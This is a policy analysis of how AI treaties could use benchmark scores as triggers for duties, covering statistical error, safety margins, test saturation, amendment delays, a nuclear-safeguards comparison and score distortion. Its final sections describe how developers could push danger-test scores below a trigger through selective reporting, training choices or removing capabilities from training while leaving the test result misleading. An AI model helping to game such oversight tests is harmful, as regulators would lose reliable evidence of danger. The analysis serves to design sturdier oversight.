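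Epoch AI says that a model's score may shift slightly as new results come in, even if nobody retests the model, and that the anchors may be revisited. A treaty would have to freeze the data, code and anchors or specify who may change them. The scores also carry some statistical uncertainty. Epoch AI puts o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, so o3 would set off a trigger at 146, but the parties could not be very confident that its true score was above that level.

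The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, says this is untrue but makes the assumption because it is simple. It works well for most benchmarks. But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. A specialised model can have a low index value and still be very capable in its own field, which is the case that worries people about biology.

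An index for one field would track a specific danger more closely than the general index. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 to produce a cyber version. Epoch AI rescales its field versions to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, and warns against using them to follow long-term progress in a field. A cyber trigger set at 160 could therefore be hard to interpret several years later.

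### Equal steps on a scale

The index is linear in the sense that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but danger does not necessarily rise in equal steps with the score. When the index launched, Epoch AI noted that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a 10-point gain would quadruple the horizon, from 1 hour to 4 for one model and from 4 hours to 16 for a stronger one.

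Equal gains in score can raise the chance of a successful attack by very different amounts. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of them must succeed, and a model's chance at each follows the index formula with a slope of 0.1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the steps succeeds at each one half the time and completes the attack about once in a thousand attempts. A model 10 points higher succeeds at each step 73% of the time and completes the attack 4% of the time. Another 10 points raise the overall chance to 28%, and 10 more raise it to 62%. The third gain adds 33 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the first.

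Time horizons have a similar problem. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Drafters who add a heavier duty at each doubling of the horizon, or at every 10 index points, would have no particular reason to expect the danger to rise in the same proportion.

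### A trial with novices

Righetti had recommended working back from a randomised trial with non-experts, and later became a senior author of one. For that trial, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence.

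The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

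Of the four measures, this one is the closest to actual harm and probably the most expensive, and no agency could run such a trial for every model near a trigger level. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of about 22,600 hours in a fully equipped laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the trial finished.

The wording of the clause also matters a great deal, because few participants finished. Suppose a duty begins if a trial shows that AI at least doubles novices' success. This trial did not show that, so the duty would not begin. If instead the duty begins unless a trial rules out a doubling, it would begin on the same data, because the interval reaches 2.62. The first wording also rewards small trials, which are more likely to miss a real effect. At the observed completion rates, this trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting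 a doubling of the odds of success.

### Whether a score tracks danger

A test is valid if it measures what its users care about, which here is danger. The models of mid-2025 are a good example because researchers tested roughly the same generation in several ways. o3 beat most experts on written virology questions, but access to o3 and similar models made no clear difference to whether novices finished laboratory tasks.

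Zhang and colleagues ran an intermediate kind of test, in which novices worked on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison. A trigger based on either kind of computer test would probably have applied to these models, but one that required a proven doubling in the laboratory would not have.

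Zhang and colleagues conclude that more people could now get enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse. Hong and colleagues conclude that knowledge tests may overstate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory. Both conclusions can be true because novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

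Hong and colleagues warn against treating the laboratory result as a worst-case estimate, though, because people are getting better at using AI and newer tools make fewer errors in biology. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the novices using them, so a more skilled user could have got more out of them. The laboratory trial could also overstate the danger, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Their virus is also generally simpler to build than influenza, as Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

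Treaty drafters may get the most from an expensive trial by using it to check a cheap test. This trial suggests that a trigger set at expert level on virology questions would apply before anyone could show a large effect in the laboratory. That seems too early for a ban on further training, but reasonable for an inspection.

### Sampling error at the 60% line

Even on a perfectly valid test, scores depend partly on luck. Suppose testers draw 200 independent tasks from a very large pool each time they run Test T. A model's true rate is the share of the whole pool that it would solve. A model with a true rate of 57% should stay below the 60% trigger level, but it could reach that level if the draw happens to include more of the tasks it can solve.

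The standard error measures the typical size of that luck. For a true rate p and n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so here it is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points. The trigger level is 3 points above the model's true rate, which is 3/3.5 = 0.86 standard errors. On a bell curve, about 20% of results fall at least that far above the middle, so the model triggers the duty about one time in five.

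If a model's true rate is 63%, its score has a standard error of 3.4 points, which puts the true rate 0.88 standard errors above the 60% line. The model will score below the line about 19% of the time, and the duty will not begin. If its developer may take three fresh draws and report the lowest, the duty begins only if all three scores reach 60%. The chance of that is 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.53, so the duty does not begin in the other 47% of cases.

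The bell curve is slightly inaccurate because a model can only solve a whole number of tasks. Allowing for that gives 22%, 17% and 43% instead. The table below compares several rules using this more accurate method.

| Rule | 57% model triggers | 63% model escapes, one draw | 63% model escapes, lowest of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of 200 tasks | 22% | 17% | 43% |
| Lower confidence bound reaches 60% (132 of 200 tasks) | under 1% | 79% | 99% |
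| Upper confidence bound reaches 60% (109 of 200 tasks) | 78% | under 1% | 2% |
| 60% of 800 tasks | 5% | 4% | 11% |

A confidence bound adds or subtracts an allowance for luck from the test score, here 1.645 standard errors for 95% one-sided confidence. If the duty begins only when the lower bound reaches 60%, the agency must be nearly sure that the model is over the line. The 57% model then almost never triggers the duty, but the 63% model usually doesn't either. With the upper bound, the 63% model almost always triggers the duty, but the 57% model usually does too. Each bound reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so the choice depends on whether false triggers or missed ones do more harm.

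More tasks reduce both errors. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the standard error, because n is under a square root, but only if the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks came in 40 groups of five, and a model always solved or failed a whole group together, the test would provide only 40 independent results, and the standard error would be 7.8 points instead of 3.5. METR's tasks come in families of similar tasks, and its confidence intervals allow for this.

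A no-retest rule would bring the 63% model's chance of escape back down from 43% to 17%. The rule would have to treat a slightly altered model as the same model, or the developer could get another draw by making a trivial change. If a retest is unavoidable, for example after a technical failure, the treaty could count every completed task instead of using the lowest score. Three full draws would then make a 600-task test, which the 63% model would escape about 6% of the time.

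If every model faces the same 200 tasks, running them again will not show whether the tasks happen to suit one developer's models. METR considers task selection the most important source of uncertainty in its results, ahead of any choice of statistical method.

### Tying the level to a risk judgement

To turn the 1% break-even point from the first section into a trigger level, the parties need to know what score corresponds to a 1% chance that a model is dangerous. No test can establish this, because the chance also depends on who would misuse the model, what else they would need, and what defences they would face.

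In a survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the laboratory trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. If the parties would not accept a doubling of that risk, they would have to set the trial's trigger below a fivefold benefit.

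Such forecasts can be wrong, so relying on them too heavily is risky. Before the laboratory results came out, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, but AI had no clear effect on success. Their views on outbreaks moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. That helps a negotiation, though people can converge on a wrong answer.

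Cybersecurity presents a similar difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting thresholds and testing against them can be hard. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) objects that benchmarks treat each capability in isolation and don't measure the risk itself. A model that finds software flaws may do little harm unless it can also exploit them. The paper proposes modeling the whole path from capability to damage, which gives experts specific steps to disagree about.

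The trigger score also depends on how the parties combine expert opinions. Suppose half the experts think a model that scores 60% on Test T has a 3% chance of being dangerous, and half think it has a 0.1% chance. The average is 1.55%, which is above 1%, so the duty should begin by a score of 60%. If the parties had instead averaged the trigger levels each expert proposed, the unworried half might have raised the result well above 60%. Averaging the probabilities gives more weight to the experts who see a serious danger, which makes sense when a missed trigger is so much worse than a false one.

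### Choosing a safety margin

A safety margin is the gap between the score at which the parties think the duty becomes worthwhile and the lower score at which it begins. Suppose they set the first score at 70% on Test T with the best possible elicitation. They think the testers' methods may fall 5 points short of that, so a model at this level would have a true rate of 65% under test conditions. The standard error at 65% is 3.4 points, and subtracting 1.645 standard errors, or 5.5 points, gives 59.5%, which is roughly the 60% in the clause. A model exactly at the 70% level would then score below 60% and avoid the duty about 6% of the time.

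With this margin, some models below the agreed danger level will trigger the duty. A well-elicited model that would score 66% with the best methods, for example, usually will. The parties should choose the margin by weighing the same harms they weighed when choosing the level, and accept a wider margin for an inspection than for a ban. They should also avoid counting the same doubt twice. If the experts already allowed for weak elicitation when they judged how dangerous a 60% score was, subtracting 5 more points for it would make the clause stricter than intended.

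For a time horizon, the margin makes more sense as a ratio than as a number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the parties place the danger at 16 hours, that error alone would justify a trigger at about 7 hours. Judging by o3's interval, an index needs a margin of only a few points for statistical error. But a general index may need a much larger margin for a specialised model whose dangerous skill barely affects its overall value. For that model, a test in the dangerous field would work better than a lower trigger on the index.

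## How a fixed test and a fixed score go out of date

A score trigger can be well designed when states sign the treaty and still fail a few years later, because the text stays the same while models improve. Leading models might all score close to 100% on Test T, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. Ordinary models, not just exceptional ones, might reach the trigger level. Or a new danger might appear in a field that Test T does not cover. Raising the trigger level is the simplest amendment, but it only helps when the level is too low. States would have to add harder tasks to a saturated test and adopt a new test for a new danger.

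### Why saturation breaks a ladder but not a single trigger

A saturated test can still set off a single trigger. If the duty begins at 60%, it applies to a model that scores 99% and to any stronger model that also scores 99%, so nobody has to know which of the two is better.

Suppose instead that the treaty has a ladder of triggers on Test T: an inspection at 60%, a licence at 80% and a halt at 95%. Once leading models score 97% or more, each new one triggers all three duties. If the parties later want a heavier duty for much stronger models, they have no score left to attach it to. The council also can no longer use the score to measure progress. It might let training continue on a model that scores 98% because the developer's safeguards are good enough for it. A far more capable successor could also score 98%, and the council would have no reason, based on the score, to treat it differently.

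Errors in the scoring key can also make the highest threshold impossible to reach. If 6% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only about 94%, so a halt set to begin at 95% would never take effect.

Anthropic's safety policy provides a real example of a model outgrowing a set of tests. The policy has numbered levels, and the company used tests to show that its earlier models did not need the protections of level 4. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), by a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. Anthropic then surveyed 16 of its own researchers, who said the model could not fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The decision therefore depended on the judgement of the developer's own staff, which a treaty would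 use a score to avoid.

### How quickly recent tests saturated

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the technology outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems, or 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The test went from almost entirely unsolved to nearly solved in 14 months, though the revision makes the comparison slightly inexact.

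A series of thresholds on Tier 4 would still have worked for a short time. In the results that the software company Vellum copied from OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 73.2% and its Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. If duties had begun at 60%, 80% and 95%, Opus 5 would have reached the first threshold, Fable 5.1 the second and Astra the third. There would have been no higher threshold for a model stronger than Astra.

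Treaty drafters worry more about other dangers than about mathematics, but a benchmark closer to Test T has also gone out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many academic fields, have risen more slowly. The best model scored 8% on the full set in early 2025, according to the paper by Phan and colleagues that introduced the test. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, which account for some of the gain. The test can still distinguish leading models at that score, but a ladder of score thresholds has only about 26 points left above it.

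During 2026, METR's time-horizon tasks became too easy to measure the most capable models. On May 8, METR issued a warning about measurements of horizons above 16 hours. A treaty with triggers at 8, 16 and 32 hours would then have been unable to use the 32-hour trigger. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published results from harder tasks, on which public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. METR had extended the range it could measure in about six months, but only for tasks with answers that testers can check.

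Each extension costs more than the last because someone has to time skilled people on longer tasks. The METR researcher calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work (2 × 50 × 32) and could easily cost over a million dollars. Building the tasks also takes time, so models may saturate a new test before it is finished. Testers can save money by estimating the human times, but this is less accurate than measuring them. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more when it released *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

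Some abilities are also hard to score, however much is spent on the test. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers graded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. They did rate newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A treaty that used such grades would again depend on somebody's opinion of each model. The result also means that test designers can't yet save much effort by having AI write the replacement tests.

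### Levels that catch ordinary models, and tests that miss new dangers

A trigger set at a time horizon of 8 hours would have covered only a few leading models in early 2026. By November, the best public models had time horizons more than three times as long. As cheaper models catch up, the same trigger will cover many that nobody considers exceptional.

The level does not become wrong just because many models reach it, since a model does not become safer when fifty others can do the same things. If a model with an 8-hour horizon could run a damaging cyber operation in 2026, and nothing else has changed, it can still do so in 2028.

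The level is too low only if the duty now prevents less harm. Defenders may have fixed the flaws that such a model could exploit, or an equally capable model may be free for anyone to download, so that stopping one more makes little difference. The break-even chance of 1% in the first section was based on a missed trigger doing 99 times as much harm as a false one. If better defences cut that to 9 times, the break-even chance rises to 10%, and the parties should move the trigger to the score at which one model in ten is dangerous. A party that asks to raise a level should therefore provide evidence about harm, because the number of models covered is weak evidence that the level is too low.

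A new danger that the test doesn't measure causes the opposite error, in which the duty never begins. METR's older tasks all had answers that a computer could check. Automating AI research also requires judgement, such as choosing which direction to pursue, and a model could improve at this without scoring much higher on the older tasks. METR noticed the gap and added tasks. Under a treaty, adding a test creates a new obligation, and some states may say they never agreed to it.

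### What happens during a two-year amendment

Suppose that a trigger uses METR's measure and that an amendment takes two years to come into force. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over 24 months, that gives:

growth = 2^(24/3.6) = 2^6.67 ≈ 102

The best horizon would grow about a hundredfold before the treaty text changed, from 27 hours to about 2,700 hours, which is well over a year of full-time human work. For a new level to be just out of reach on the day it took effect, the parties would have to set it at about a hundred times the best horizon on the day they proposed it.

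Slower growth changes the answer a lot, as this table shows.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 102-fold | about 2,700 hours |
| 4 months | 64-fold | about 1,700 hours |
| 7 months (METR's earlier estimate for 2019 to 2025) | 11-fold | about 290 hours |

Small errors in the estimated doubling time also matter. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis that he tried. Over two years, a doubling time 10% shorter than 3.6 months gives 170-fold growth, while one 10% longer gives 67-fold growth. A faster amendment process helps the parties more than a better forecast, because the horizon only about triples in six months.

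The calculation assumes that growth continues at the same rate. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian revise many of METR's individual estimates but do not dispute the exponential growth. However, the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential. METR notes that if growth follows such a curve, small differences in the data would lead to wildly different estimates of where it levels off.

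*METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing spending. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. If growth fell back to threefold a year, horizons would rise ninefold during the amendment.

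The calculation also does not measure whether danger grows as fast as the score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. Such a gap would make false triggers more common, because the treaty counts the test result and models would reach the trigger level well before they could do the corresponding work in practice.

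On a capability index, the same two-year delay adds points instead of multiplying hours. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so two more years at that rate would add about 28 points. In November, Epoch put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, already 14 points above the example trigger of 160 from the last section. If scores kept rising at the same rate, the best model would score about 202 by the time an amendment proposed that month took effect.

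Epoch AI roughly equates 5 points with one doubling of the time horizon, so 28 points is 5.6 doublings, or about 49-fold growth. That is roughly half the hundredfold figure, but horizons double so quickly that the two estimates differ by only about four months of progress.

The index projection assumes that progress continues in a straight line and that a point represents the same gain in ability at 200 as at 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* disputes the second assumption, arguing that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much, so a steady 14 points a year need not be a steady gain in ability. The pace may also differ between fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so a trigger for biological danger might go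 out of date more slowly than the general index suggests.

The index growth rate also gives a rough idea of how long a single benchmark will last. If the best model scores 50% on a benchmark when the parties propose an amendment, the expected top score 28 index points later is 90% on a benchmark with WeirdML's gentle slope and 99.7% on one with ARC-AGI's steep slope. On a steep test, a ladder could saturate before the amendment that created it takes effect.

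### Whether an index avoids saturation

A capability index has an advantage over Test T, whose scale stops at 100%. The index's scale has no maximum, so when leading models solve one benchmark, Epoch AI can add a harder one and place new models higher on the same scale. But the index can still saturate, because it can only measure as high as its hardest benchmarks.

Suppose leading models have completely solved every benchmark except one, which has 50 problems and a slope of 0.1. Near the middle of the scale, solving 26 problems instead of 25 adds 0.8 index points. Near the top, solving 49 instead of 48 adds 7.1 points, or about half a year of progress at the recent rate, so a single ambiguous problem could decide whether a model reached the trigger. For a model that solves all 50, the formula gives no finite value, because a higher ability always fits the result better.

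Adding new benchmarks keeps the index from saturating, but the treaty must allow them. If the parties freeze the index's data and code, as they might to stop scores from shifting, its hardest problems stay the same and it eventually saturates. If they keep it open, somebody must keep producing harder tests for it to stay useful, with the same rising costs that METR faces. An index makes it easier to replace benchmarks, since old and new ones can overlap and the trigger can keep the same number, but someone must still choose what to add.

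### The nuclear numbers that states have kept

States may not change a number even when they know it is out of date. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to detect the diversion of material to weapons. Its inspection goals are based on the "significant quantity", which its glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded" (quoted in Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20% of that isotope. Both figures allow for material lost in manufacturing.

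*The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995), written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that these figures were far too high. The Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. Cochran and Paine estimated that the same design with 3 kg would produce 1,000 tons, and that a sophisticated design would need only 1 kg. American designers had tested weapons with 1 to 2 kg in 1951. Cochran and Paine wanted the IAEA to lower the figures to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235.

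They used an imaginary fuel plant to show what the change would mean. Each year about 15 kg of plutonium sticks inside the equipment. The operators can measure it only to within 10%, so the uncertainty grows from 1.5 kg after one year to 7.5 kg after five. With a threshold of 8 kg, inspectors would become seriously concerned after about five years. With a threshold of 1 kg, they would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out within the first year.

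In a 1994 letter that Cochran and Paine reprint, the IAEA explained why it had kept the values. It had reviewed them repeatedly since the original analyses, which were more than 25 years old. Each time, it weighed the physics, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and found "not sufficient justification" for a change. It added that its inspections had some chance of detecting the diversion of any amount, including amounts below 8 kg.

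The agency's spokesman, David Kyd, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high, but that its member states "set the benchmarks". The states preferred the higher figures partly because of cost. The agency spent $68 million a year on inspections, and Kyd thought lower thresholds could easily double that.

Experts also disagreed about the right figure. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the American government, favored 4 kg of plutonium or somewhat less. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, doubted that terrorists could make a bomb with the smaller amounts and called a lower standard a mistake. A state that wanted to avoid the expense could cite that disagreement.

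The values were still in force when Moore wrote in December 2025. He estimates that halving the plutonium figure to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often, which makes any change "politically charged" for an agency that is chronically short of money. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* found that the detection goals had not changed in the roughly fifteen years since an earlier critique, but were no longer applied universally.

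The IAEA could change these values without amending a treaty, because the standard safeguards agreement refers to "significant quantities", while the figures come from an expert advisory group and appear in the agency's glossary. Moving a trigger level from a treaty into an annex may therefore do little good if the level would still be hard for the parties to change.

An outdated trigger level could also do more damage than an outdated significant quantity. Inspections designed to detect the loss of 8 kg may still detect the loss of 3 kg, but a model that scores 59% on Test T faces no duty. An amendment to raise a level that catches too many models will have plenty of supporters, because it saves developers and inspectors money. But writing harder tasks or adding a test for a new danger costs money and brings more models under control, and the IAEA's members have put off that kind of change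 for decades.

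## How developers and models distort the score

A developer that scored low on Test T would avoid the duty but lose customers. Most published evidence on distorted AI test scores comes from the market, where companies want to look capable, so most documented distortions push scores up. Only some of that evidence applies to a treaty clause under which companies would rather score low.

### Which score a developer wants

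| Use of the score | Score the developer wants | Result of a successful distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Attracting customers | High | Customers pay for ability the model lacks |
| Danger test that starts a duty | Low | A missed trigger |
| Safety test that earns permission | High | Permission for an unsafe model |

Evidence from the market applies most directly to safety tests. If a treaty let a company resume training once its model scored 90% on a test of safe behaviour, the company would want to raise that score, just as it now wants to rank higher on coding leaderboards.

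Many of the usual distortions would hurt the developer on a danger test. Test answers that slip into the training data raise the score and bring it closer to triggering the treaty duty, so a company would have good reason to clean its data. Other findings about distorted scores apply better to danger tests. A company that can test many versions and report one can pick the lowest score as easily as the highest. And if training can raise a test score without improving related abilities, it can plausibly also lower a score while leaving those abilities intact, though studies of inflated scores don't prove that.

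One test can give a developer reasons to want both a high score and a low one. In 2024 OpenAI helped build SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that companies soon used to advertise their models. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) called this kind of coding ability a key component of the "Medium" risk level in the company's safety framework. A high score was therefore good for sales but also, at least in principle, a reason for more caution.

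A drafter could use that conflict by tying the trigger to scores that customers care about. A developer that lowered its result on a coding test or a general capability index would look worse to customers, whereas hardly anyone chooses a chatbot for its virology score. The protection fails if the company can submit one version for testing and sell another. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found no guarantee that the version of a model listed on one popular leaderboard was the one available to the public. Inspectors would have to check that the tested version matches the one on sale.

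### How test material gets into training

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four routes to contamination. A developer that copies much of the internet may pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and lessons that explain the answers. It may also train on questions and answers written in the benchmark's style, or deliberately include the test items to raise its score. *BAITBENCH* (2026) adds that even without leaked text, a developer that repeatedly submits models to the same secret test can learn about its tasks from the scores.

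Developers try to filter test material out of their training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. Tasks with the same meaning are the hardest to catch. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting the original questions leaves behind paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions that still lead a model toward the answer.

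Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how common such leftovers are. They searched about 260 gigabytes of the model Olmo 3's public training data for "semantic duplicates", items that look different from a test task but teach a model how to solve it. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one, as did 76% of the problems in a set from CodeForces, a programming competition site. They also tested filters that several developers have published, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

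To test how much duplicates help, they then split a benchmark in half, trained the model on duplicates of one half and tested it on both. On MuSR, which asks questions about short stories such as murder mysteries, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. In a further experiment, duplicates made up only 4 in every 10,000 training items, the rate they estimate for real training data, and scores on unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points.

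Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned to do this kind of test and little else. This evidence is weaker because Olmo 3 scored only 28% on the related benchmark for MuSR, close to the 24% expected from guessing, so a modest real improvement might not have shown up. The gain also varied between benchmarks. On MBPP, semantic duplicates added 7 points on unseen items.

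If the pattern holds for Test T, neither searching the training data for its 200 tasks nor giving the model a second set of 200 in exactly the same style would settle whether a score is inflated. A contaminated model might score 62% when its underlying ability is that of a 52% model, and its developer would then ask the council to discount the result. Accepting that excuse would reward careless handling of data. The treaty could instead let the developer request and pay for a fresh test, and keep the duty in force until the result arrives.

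### Training toward the test

A developer can raise a model's score on a test without seeing the test's tasks, by training the model on questions with a similar format and similar subjects. Singh and colleagues showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. As they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

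Dominguez-Olmedo and others called this "training on the test task" in 2024. They remedied it by giving every model the same practice material before testing, so that none had a head start. This could also help with a danger trigger, because practice might restore a skill that a developer had kept out of the training data.

Singh and colleagues also found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. But publishing only the best result would favour any company allowed to do it, regardless of who reported the practice.

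For a company that wants a low score, 27 attempts would be almost a guarantee. In the earlier example, a model that would solve 63% of all possible tasks had a 17% chance of scoring below the 60% trigger on one draw of 200 tasks. With 27 equally able versions, each facing its own draw, the chance that at least one scores below 60% is:

1 − 0.83^27 = 0.993

Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score and limit developers to perhaps three private versions at a time. A treaty would also have to specify which score counts. Counting only the highest would be unfair to the developer, because 27 versions of a 57% model would almost certainly include one that reached the trigger by luck. Pooling the results of near-identical versions, as with retests of a single model, avoids both selective reporting and triggers caused by lucky scores.

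### Two coding tests that OpenAI abandoned

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems from public code. For each, a model must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to choose the 500. Despite this review, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision.

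One reason was that the scoring was still faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some hidden tests, for example, required a particular function name that was not in the problem description. A model that failed all the flawed problems could score at most 83.6%, and the best models had reached 80.9%.

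The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others about every problem, over as many as 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Remembering the original fix is especially helpful on a faulty problem, because the fix contains the detail that the hidden test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it solved all of them from memory, contamination added 6.2 points to its score.

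OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some hidden tests rejected correct fixes or accepted incomplete ones. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of the 80.3% score came from broken tasks.

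The market incentive to score well helped to uncover these faults. OpenAI's first audit looked at problems that its model had failed, as a company seeking a higher score would. Under a score trigger, developers would want lower scores, so they would complain about tasks that are too easy to pass and keep quiet about correct answers marked wrong. The treaty therefore needs someone other than the developers to audit the failures.

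### A model with some of its hacking skill removed

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot deliberately reduced a dangerous ability in its new model and published the effect on the score (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws during training, and traced this to security material in two training stages. It removed the material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. On the company's own test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%.

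*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, K3, scored 33.3% and a rival from DeepSeek scored 85.7%. A treaty trigger set at 85% on this test would have applied to the version before the cuts and to the DeepSeek model, but not to the model Moonshot released. That is a good outcome if the cuts caused a real loss of ability, since the trigger would have encouraged a company to build a model that was worse at hacking. But if the cuts lowered only the test score, the company would have avoided the treaty duty while releasing an equally dangerous model.

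Moonshot said it wanted to limit misuse, and it removed a whole subject from training, which makes a real loss of capability more likely than if it had removed material resembling the test. But outsiders cannot check the comparison, and it may depend on very few tasks. All four percentages match a 21-task test with 19, 17, 7 and 18 tasks solved. If the test had fewer than 200 tasks, the number of tasks must be a multiple of 21. With 21 tasks, the cuts would account for a difference of only two tasks, which could easily be luck.

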